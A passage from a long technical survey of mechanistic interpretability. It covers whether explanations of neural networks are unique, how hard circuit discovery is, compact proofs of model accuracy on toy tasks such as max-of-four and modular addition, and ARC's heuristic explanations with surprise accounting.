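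Most researchers use linear maps, in practice rotations or reflections of activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task perfectly, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer. They also assume that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of any text.

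A tournament algorithm for finding the largest of four numbers shows roughly why this works. It picks the larger of the first two, picks the larger of the last two, and compares the winners. For 8, 41, 17 and 42, the winners are 41 and 42. If we replace 41 with 60, the first winner for 60, 3, 5 and 9, the algorithm should answer 60 instead of 42.

Nothing requires the small transformer to run a tournament. But suppose each of its 16,777,216 inputs produces a different activation just before the final matrix. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activation and output the two winners, which for one input are 41 and 42. We replace 41 with 60 and apply the map in reverse. Since the map can be as complicated as we like, we can choose one that turns the altered values into an activation for which the final matrix outputs 60. The network then gives the answer a tournament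 would give, and would do so for every other swap, even though the map made all the comparisons.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether this could happen in practice, using Pythia language models and sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Their algorithm checks whether the second half of the sentence repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the other name. Their map was a reversible neural network, trained so that the language model's answers after each swap would match the algorithm's.

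Sutter and colleagues got perfect agreement even with untrained models, whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the agreement isn't evidence that they use the algorithm. Of the four model sizes they studied, only the two larger ones ever learned the task. The largest, with 410 million parameters, started to learn it around step 3,000 of training, but with the most complex map, agreement was almost perfect at every stage, including the first. With a linear map, agreement roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

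The proof and the experiment support each other, but neither shows that causal abstraction is useless. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, agreement was low. The map seems to have learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the model's activations. Researchers could therefore catch some false matches, but not all, by testing the map on inputs that differ substantially from the training data. In other experiments, the maps did work on new examples of the same kind.

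### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that if people want an explanation in order to predict what a network will do, or to change it, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. For example, someone can predict the four-neuron network's answers with either of its circuits, and may be able to make one of Yavuz's models say "Simba" using any of several groups of neurons.

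This reply is convincing as long as the explanations agree about whatever researchers plan to do. In that case, researchers who value prediction and control don't need a unique explanation. But the two circuits in the four-neuron network, which predict the same output for every input, predict different results if someone disables P and Q. An engineer who believed that {P, Q} was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect disabling them to remove the behaviour, which would be a serious mistake if the behaviour were dangerous.

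Others think there is a fact about how a network works, and that two incompatible accounts of it can't both be right. They need stricter criteria, and the alignment map is the natural place to start. If researchers allow only linear maps, the proof by Sutter and colleagues no longer applies. This restriction would be reasonable if the linear representation hypothesis held for every variable, but researchers have not established that. Researchers who allow only linear maps also can't use their results as independent evidence for the hypothesis.

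Researchers had a similar argument about probing. A complex classifier can learn almost any property from a network's activations, and may compute the property itself. Some researchers responded by measuring how well their classifiers could learn arbitrary labels, and others by counting the bits needed to describe what a classifier had learned. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They suspect the variables in their own experiment are linear, because the results with linear maps tracked the model's performance so closely, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They advise researchers to decide case by case.

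Another approach is to require an explanation to pass several tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes adding two to the usual ones. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that different inputs for the same task lead to roughly the same circuit, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks lead to different circuits. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, were consistent but not specific, largely because they kept including the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific but not consistent. Extra criteria can rule out bad explanations, but no test can determine which level of detail is right.

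### Random networks as controls

The experiment on untrained models also suggests a simple control, which is to apply the whole procedure, including the search for a map, to networks with the same design and random weights. If the explanation scores 100% on both the trained network and the random ones, the score is no evidence of what the trained network learned. If training made no difference to the score, the probability of the explanation scoring higher on the trained network than on each of 19 random ones would be at most 1 in 20.

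*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known demonstration of a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the large number of comparisons, the standard analysis showed apparent responses in areas of the salmon's brain.

Using random networks as a control can show that a score depends on training, but it can't show which of two explanations is correct if both score much higher on the trained network. A higher score on the trained network is also weak evidence for an explanation, since training changes many things besides the mechanism the researcher has in mind. For example, it changes the typical size of activations, which could affect the score by itself.

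An experiment by Yavuz shows how a sensible control can fail to test what matters. He asked a small model to choose a country's capital from two options, and found 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect also carried over to new questions. This looks like good evidence that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals.

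He then replaced the activations of those 12 neurons with their activations on questions about other countries, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question was, so they could not have carried much information about any particular country. The model needed this constant signal to work normally, much as Donkey Kong needed transistors that weren't specific to that game. The right control depends on the claim, so random neurons were suitable for testing whether these 12 mattered, but testing whether they stored the answer called for activations from questions about other countries.

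### How hard it is to find the best circuit

If several circuits pass, a researcher might accept only the smallest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard such a circuit is to find. Earlier work, such as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), had addressed similar questions about which parts of an input explain a decision. Adolfi and colleagues instead studied the neurons inside an MLP, which can be a whole network or part of a transformer.

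One of their problems is to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that, by themselves, give the same output as the whole network on one input. Checking a proposed set is easy, because we only have to run it. Finding one is much harder. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra neuron. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but a network of 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ subsets, which is too many to test one by one.

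Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are NP-hard. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Many of the problems also remain hard if we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or a method that gives the right answer only with high probability. Some are harder still, including ones that require a circuit to match the network on every possible input, where even checking a candidate may be difficult.

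They also identify easier problems that are still worth solving. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary for it, though others may not be. For a single input, we can find one by putting the neurons in any order and removing them from the front. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. By repeatedly halving the search range, we can find such a neuron among 1,000 with about ten tests. A different order may give a different circuit, and the method is fast partly because it doesn't look for a unique answer.

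These results describe the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every network and every input, which leaves open whether the networks people actually train are among the hard ones. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that little is known about the structure of trained networks, and they suggest that the failures of existing methods are a sign that real cases are hard too. Those failures could also have other causes, such as poor test data or badly chosen replacement values.

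The hardness results rule out a general-purpose program that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network, so an automatic method for finding the best explanation has to rely on some assumption about the networks it will be used on. A network may still have a short explanation that people could recognise. A researcher might find a good circuit from knowledge of the task, as Wang and colleagues did, and then check it. Researchers might also avoid the hard cases by training networks to have few connections, as Gao and colleagues did.

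## Can a proof show that an explanation is complete?

An explanation found by guesswork still needs to be checked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. This check does not depend on test sentences or replacement values. A good explanation should make the proof short and bring the proven share close to the true one.

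### From an explanation to a theorem

Every theorem in this approach has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b$$

$M$ is the network, $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer, and $D$ gives the frequency of each input. The function $f$ scores the network's answer, and the theorem is that the average score is at least $b$. For the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues treat all inputs as equally likely and let $f$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $b$ is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

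The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore make this lower bound worse, but it can't make it false. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of steps the program takes. They don't count the time a researcher spends studying the network beforehand.

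Two proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest, while stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Running it on half the inputs can guarantee about half the accuracy. In his interview with Filan, Gross calls this straight line between effort and guaranteed accuracy the baseline. An explanation has to guarantee more accuracy than this for the same effort.

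Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity. Their own framework left open how to measure simplicity, and proof length is one way to do so. The method also penalizes the trivial explanation that lists every weight, because a person who has only that list can do no better than run the inputs one by one. It penalizes "It computes the maximum" too, because that statement is very short but somebody would still have to show that these particular weights compute the maximum.

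Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as an extreme form of ablation. The proof in effect sets every unexplained part to whatever value would do the most damage, rather than to zero, an average or a value from another input. An answer counts as right only if it is still right under those worst-case values.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained the small transformer 151 times from different random starting weights, and the networks got 99.92% of inputs right on average. The attention head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. On 8, 41, 17 and 42, the head would take about 77% of its blend from 42 and 23% from 41.

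The researchers described each network mainly with the two tables from the mathematical framework of transformers, one for attention and one for what each number adds to the answers' scores. They used a third table for what the last number adds to those scores without going through the head. The attention table was very simple. It amounts to a list of how big each number is, and its largest component was about 600 times the size of the next. In the second table, numbers from about 7 upwards add most to their own score, so the head copies what it attends to. Only 2,401 of the 16,777,216 inputs consist entirely of numbers below 7. The third table and the order of the numbers contributed very little.

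The explanation is therefore that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies them. Most readers would probably accept this explanation. To see how much they could prove from it, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, consisting of the brute-force proof, one "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a shorter kind of proof.

The cubic proof is named for the number of cases it checks, which grows with the cube of how many numbers are possible, here 64. To show that the network is right on 8, 41, 17 and 42, it checks only simpler sequences with the same largest and last number and at most one other number, such as 41, 41, 41 and 42. This works, roughly, because the head's shares of attention add up to one, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. Gross told Filan that this step requires only the insight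 that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They treat all numbers well below the maximum alike and assume the worst case for them. They also bound different parts of the network separately, which saves work but can make the bound looser. Suppose two parts contribute to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. When the maximum is 20, the first part adds 0 and the second adds between 9 and 11. When the maximum is 50, the first adds 10 and the second adds between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 − 1 = −1 and can't rule out a mistake. We can fix this by moving the second part's average for each maximum into the first part. The first part then always adds 10 and the second adds between −1 and 1, so the separate worst cases give 10 − 1 = 9.

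The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and dimensions to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
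| Sub-cubic with a simplified attention table | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on what the simplification omits | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

If the structure the proof assumes is correct, the unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves little more than the entries of the three tables.

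The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The same number of operations would be enough to run only about four inputs one by one. This is an impressive result for one insight, but the rest of the explanation added much less. The sub-cubic proofs are at most 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lose at least 25 points of accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, but they call the correlation only suggestive.

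There is better evidence that accurate explanations give tighter bounds. Some of the 151 networks had attention tables that were closer to a simple list of sizes. Proofs that assumed such a list gave higher bounds for those networks, even though all the proofs were the same length.

The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying. The network has to pass 64 different numbers through activations with only 32 dimensions, and nobody understood this step in enough detail to avoid multiplying out the whole table. By this standard, "the head copies what it attends to" is true but does not fully explain the copying.

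### How small errors add up to an empty bound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying and show that the leftover parts don't matter. In practice they don't matter, and Gross thinks that removing them from the attention table may even improve the network slightly. But each leftover matrix looks almost random, and it is hard to give a short proof that random-looking matrices stay small when multiplied.

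Suppose every entry in the four leftover matrices is 1 or −1. Each entry in their product is then a sum of $32^3$ = 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the size of the sum is typically around $\sqrt{32{,}768} \approx 181$. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for every term having the same sign, so its bound is 32,768. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guaranteed accuracy was trivial. They call this problem compounding structureless noise.

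A proof's guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing it. One proof simplified the table of what the last number adds directly and used a crude bound for the remainder. It guaranteed right answers on about 57 of the 16,777,216 inputs. Another used a better bound on the same remainder and guaranteed right answers on 63.3% of inputs, with about the same number of operations. Both proofs use the same account of the network, so the gap between their guarantees doesn't reflect a difference in understanding.

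In a small network, a proof can easily avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices together. A larger network has nonlinear steps between the matrices, and a proof would have to consider every way those steps might combine the errors. Gross suggests training networks further to suppress the noise, or replacing random-looking arrangements with systematic ones that are easier to bound. The Alignment Research Center has pursued another option, which is to argue about what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case.

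### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is the usual example of a task whose learned algorithm researchers understand. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer did it by placing numbers on a circle. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that contains terms of the form

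$$\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The frequency $k$ sets how fast the numbers go round the circle, and the network uses a handful of frequencies at once.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks use a different method. They called Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference as one between multiplying and adding, since a clock network has to multiply coordinates of its two inputs to add their angles, while a pizza network simply adds the two points. In our example, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, half of 420, and the network then doubles the angle. The drawback is that the halfway point may be close to the centre. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is exactly at the centre and has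 no direction. The pizza score is therefore

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(k(a+b-c))$$

and the first factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5 but zero for 9 and 3. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

Neither account explains how the network's MLP computes its output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described only what goes into the MLP and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues ran every input to confirm that the MLP doubles the angle. A proof based on either account would have to do the same, so for the MLP it would be no shorter than a brute-force proof.

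Yip and colleagues trained pizza networks to add modulo 59 and found that the MLP estimates the area under a curve. The standard way to do this by hand is to draw rectangles under the curve and add up their areas, and each of the network's 512 neurons in effect contributes one rectangle. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

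where ReLU, the network's nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. The left side contains half the angle, which is what the MLP receives, and the right side contains the full angle. Yip and colleagues noticed the pattern because each neuron has one angle $\phi$ in its incoming weights and almost exactly twice that angle in its outgoing weights.

This explanation let them bound the MLP's error by going through the neurons once instead of running every pair of inputs. For the four frequencies in their main network, they proved that the rectangles differ from the true area by at most 48% to 70% of its typical size. Any figure below 100% counts as a real guarantee, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The gap arises because the network makes some rectangles too large and others too small in ways that mostly cancel. They don't understand this cancellation and could not find a way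 to prove it with little computation.

Yip and colleagues also found a mistake in the accepted picture. The scores of this supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which add a term proportional to

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

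For 9 and 3, the first factor, including the minus sign, is +1, so the extra term favours the right answer most where the pizza method is weakest. Someone who only classified this network as "pizza" would have missed the term that corrects the method's main flaw.

The two algorithms may also be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responded to roughly every fourth number, which narrows down the answer, and other groups narrowed it down differently. So researchers disagree even about whether networks trained on this task use two algorithms or one.

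### Two half-explanations of the same networks

Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that combine shuffles. Suppose a network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles the group $S_5$. Modular addition is also a group operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, presents the algorithm for modular addition as a special case of a general one. On this account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a shuffle.

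In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and proposed that it uses a different algorithm. They found neurons that treat all the shuffles in a set alike, such as all those that move the second card to fifth place. Such a neuron is inactive when the right answer belongs to its set, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside the set.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had made real observations but missed how they fit together. The network learns a small set of vectors that every shuffle rearranges among themselves. In the simplest case for five cards, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. The network then uses a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. This explains both the matrices and the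 sets. A matrix can rearrange the vectors, and all shuffles that send a vector to the same place have the same effect on a neuron that depends on that vector.

It also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional way of representing the shuffles much more often than another, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The common one needs only five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

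To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. If the idealised network puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and the real network's lead can be at most 3 points smaller, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the idealised network's lead is larger than this possible reduction. In the idealised network based on their own explanation, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so checking one input is enough for all 14,400.

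They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Brute force took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, and their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. They found that many of these failed networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out neurons for some pairs of vectors. Excluding those networks raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. For the explanation based on sets, the guarantee was 0% for every network.

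That zero shows how strict the test is, because the networks do have the property that Stander and colleagues described. But the description doesn't determine the neurons' weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst weights that fit it. Many of the weights that fit would make a neuron quiet for the right set but also for many other inputs, and the network would then do badly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that an empty bound is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turns the explanation into a proof may do so more pessimistically than necessary. Causal interventions had the opposite weakness here, since they could appear to support a false explanation. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could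 not be true, the results pointed in the same direction.

The 45 networks with high guarantees are probably the best candidates for trained networks that researchers have fully explained. But the guarantee covers only whether the right answer gets the highest score. The explanation doesn't have to predict the scores themselves, or describe what the network does on inputs it gets wrong. A researcher could choose a stricter $f$, such as one that measures how closely the network's scores match those of the idealised network, but the bounds would be harder to prove.

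### Does a short proof require understanding?

Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can find such a proof without understanding the network. The phrase is modelled on computer science terms for problems that are as hard as any in their class. His own experience supports the claim, since whenever he got stuck shortening a proof about modular addition, he found something he had wrongly thought he understood. The group networks are further evidence, because a failed attempt to prove something about them led Wu and colleagues to discover that many of them worked differently.

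There is also some evidence against the claim. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers did not lead to qualitatively new insights. Even their short proofs take about two million operations, more than anyone would read. The understanding is in the design of the program, and another researcher could run it and check its output without having that understanding. This makes proofs attractive for automated interpretability, because people can grade an AI system's proof by its length and bound.

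Understanding a network may also not be enough to find a short proof. Gross gives the example of a child's growth, which a biologist can explain by describing the processes that cause it. To prove that the child will grow, the biologist would also have to consider every poison that could kill the child, including those lethal in tiny doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the mechanisms that are present and very little on ruling out others.

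In the small transformer, a head produces the right answer by attending to 42 and copying it. Factors that could interfere include the order of the inputs, the direct contribution of the last number, and the random-looking remainder of the attention table. A proof has to show that these factors never combine to put 41 ahead of 42.

Filan replied that neuroscientists don't seem to work this way. They say they have found Broca's area (a brain region involved in speech) without first proving that nothing else can influence it. Gross accepted that this may be reasonable for someone who wants to know how a brain or a network could do something at all, and he thinks interpretability researchers answer that question well. In his view, they need such a proof only if they claim that a particular mechanism is how the network actually works.

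He also separates two questions that a proof has to answer: how the idealised network gets the right answer, and why the real network is close enough to it. For the group networks, answering the first takes a single input, and essentially all the remaining work goes into the second. Much of that work is tedious and similar across networks. This is the best reason to think that a worst-case proof requires more than understanding. Wu and colleagues could explain their idealised network completely and still be unable to guarantee anything about a real one, because the small errors might in theory all point the same way. An engineer who has to rule out a rare failure would still have reason to worry about the empty bound, since the errors might not cancel on an unusual input.

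Gross says that "the mech interp that everyone's doing is horrible" by the standard of full proof. He expects that almost any current explanation of a large language model would give an empty bound if someone tried to turn it into a proof, except for very simple ones, such as that the model treats two capitalisations of a word alike. But he adds that most of his colleagues want something different from what a proof provides. He thinks the field is doing decently at discovering meaningful structure, with an enormous amount still to find.

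He bases his suggestions for the field on where proofs run into difficulty. He wants researchers to explain the whole network on the whole dataset, because explaining one behaviour on a few inputs saves hardly any work compared with running the network on those inputs. He also wants them to study nonlinear steps, which are the hardest parts to compress. An ideal proof would process the weights once and the inputs once, instead of reprocessing all the weights for every input.

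### Proofs about language models

With a language model, researchers must also decide what to prove. Filan objected that a guarantee about average performance doesn't address rare but catastrophic behaviour. Gross answered that these proofs divide inputs into cases, so a researcher can give dangerous cases more weight, though the bound may get much worse. For a safety theorem, he suggested starting with a weak substitute for safety, such as the claim that a second model would judge every output harmless. He didn't think this would make a model safe, but he hoped a short proof would reveal which parts of the model matter for its apparent safety.

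He doesn't expect anyone to find compact proofs about today's deployed models as they are. He thinks such proofs might be possible where the stakes are high enough that developers would change a model to make proving things about it easier.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later project that Gross worked on, tries to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads many layers at once and describes them all with one dictionary. The proof first assumes that this description is exact, then bounds how wrong it could be at each layer:

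$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error, and $\tau_l$ is the new error that arises there. If every layer could double the error and added 0.1, the bound after ten layers would be about 102. The actual bounds for the full model are vacuous, although those for a single MLP layer are not.

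Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Suppose one feature gives a neuron an input of 3 and another gives it −2. After the ReLU step, they produce 3 and 0 separately but 1 together, so we can't predict the result by adding the separate outputs. The researchers measured these interactions in a small model that writes stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. When they penalised interactions during the crosscoder's training, this share rose to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one middle layer, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. This preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The proof didn't work as a guarantee, but it helped the researchers find dictionaries that describe the network's calculations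 more simply.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something more limited. They take a sentence, construct a region of activations that covers versions of it with words swapped for synonyms, and bound the error of a dictionary's reconstruction anywhere in that region. In GPT-2 the bound grew in later layers. They also searched for bad cases and found larger errors in those layers, so the growth wasn't only due to the proofs overestimating the error.

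Ladner and Althoff show why this could matter with a request about growing a pathogen. The dictionary's most active features at first concerned pathogens, but after a small change in wording they concerned workplace culture. Somebody who relied on those features to screen requests would have let the second one through. When they retrained one dictionary with the proof in mind, its proven error fell by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would survive when words were replaced with synonyms. They suspect the model is partly responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

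These proofs require much less understanding than those of Gross and colleagues, because they cover only variations on one sentence and don't explain how the model produces its answer. They also treat each layer separately. Current methods can't follow the whole set of altered sentences through a language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from activations the model produced there.

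## Can completeness be defined without proof?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, but it does not expect such proofs to work for large networks, because they have to allow for every way in which a network's parts might interact. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a standard that is still mathematical but does not require certainty. Other researchers have looked for a formal standard by trying to divide a network's weights completely into simple mechanisms.

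### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

It is often hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because they know of no reason for zeros to be more or less common than other digits, but nobody has proved it. ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason like this. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an early layer that detects curves and helps activate a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the effect of the first. Researchers instead assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one.

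ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess based on the structure that people have pointed out so far, and treats everything else as unrelated. This default is the presumption of independence. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes a small example, a circuit that outputs TRUE when

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

is true, where $\wedge$ means "and" and each input is TRUE half the time. Each bracket is TRUE with probability 1/4. If we presume that the brackets are independent, the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both brackets use $x_2$. Once somebody points this out, we can see that the circuit only needs three inputs to be TRUE, which has probability 1/8. The first estimate was reasonable given what we had noticed, and we revised it when we noticed more.

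The same presumption handles the random-looking matrices that ruined some of the compact proofs. If their entries have independent signs, most of the errors should cancel. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

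Unlike a proven bound, an estimate can be wrong, and the person who made it can't tell whether it is too high or too low without finding the structure they missed. ARC hopes to get reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, which raises the question of how thorough the search must be. It has also tried to define a good heuristic estimator. One natural requirement is that the estimator's errors be unpredictable. *Research update* describes an attempt to express this requirement as a formal property called accuracy. The researchers ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, rejected the definition, and left the question open.

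### Counting surprise in bits

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by what it calls surprise accounting. If an event had probability $p$, its surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total surprise of a phenomenon is

$$\text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but unlike those, they have the same unit, so we can add them.

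ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. The bottom half does this with the same eight inputs, and a last gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What we have noticed so far | Bits in the explanation | Chance of TRUE per input | Bits still surprising | Total |
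|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits. The last gate could have been an AND or an OR, so it takes 1 bit to specify that it is an OR. An OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the outputs now carry only $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$ bits.

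Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two always has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, and checking each takes 1 bit. Because of this pattern, corresponding values in the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation starts at −1 and halves with each layer, because we have noticed no pattern in the AND and OR gates so far and treat them as random. By the last gate it is −0.125. Two values that are each TRUE half the time are then both FALSE with probability $\tfrac14(1 - 0.125) = 0.21875$, so the OR is TRUE with probability 0.78125. This step adds 15 bits and removes about 15, so it hardly helps by itself.

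Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this adds 7 bits. The bottom half is now the opposite of the top half. For example, if the top half were "A and B", the bottom half would be "not A or not B", and one of these is always true. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

Only the last explanation is a proof, and a heuristic explanation doesn't have to become a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its outputs as random.

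### How this differs from description length

Statisticians often choose between models by description length. They prefer the model $M$ of some data $D$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model and the second is the number needed to correct its predictions. Too simple a model leaves many corrections, and too complicated a one takes many bits to state. ARC says that total surprise is very similar to a standard statistical score of this kind, the Bayesian information criterion.

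But if we treat the circuit's 256 outputs as data, the shortest description is "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and includes nothing about the gates. In surprise accounting, we already know that the circuit always outputs TRUE and want to know why. We can look at all of its gates without adding to the total. Merely asserting the property doesn't lower the total, which falls only when we find something in the gates that makes the property more likely.

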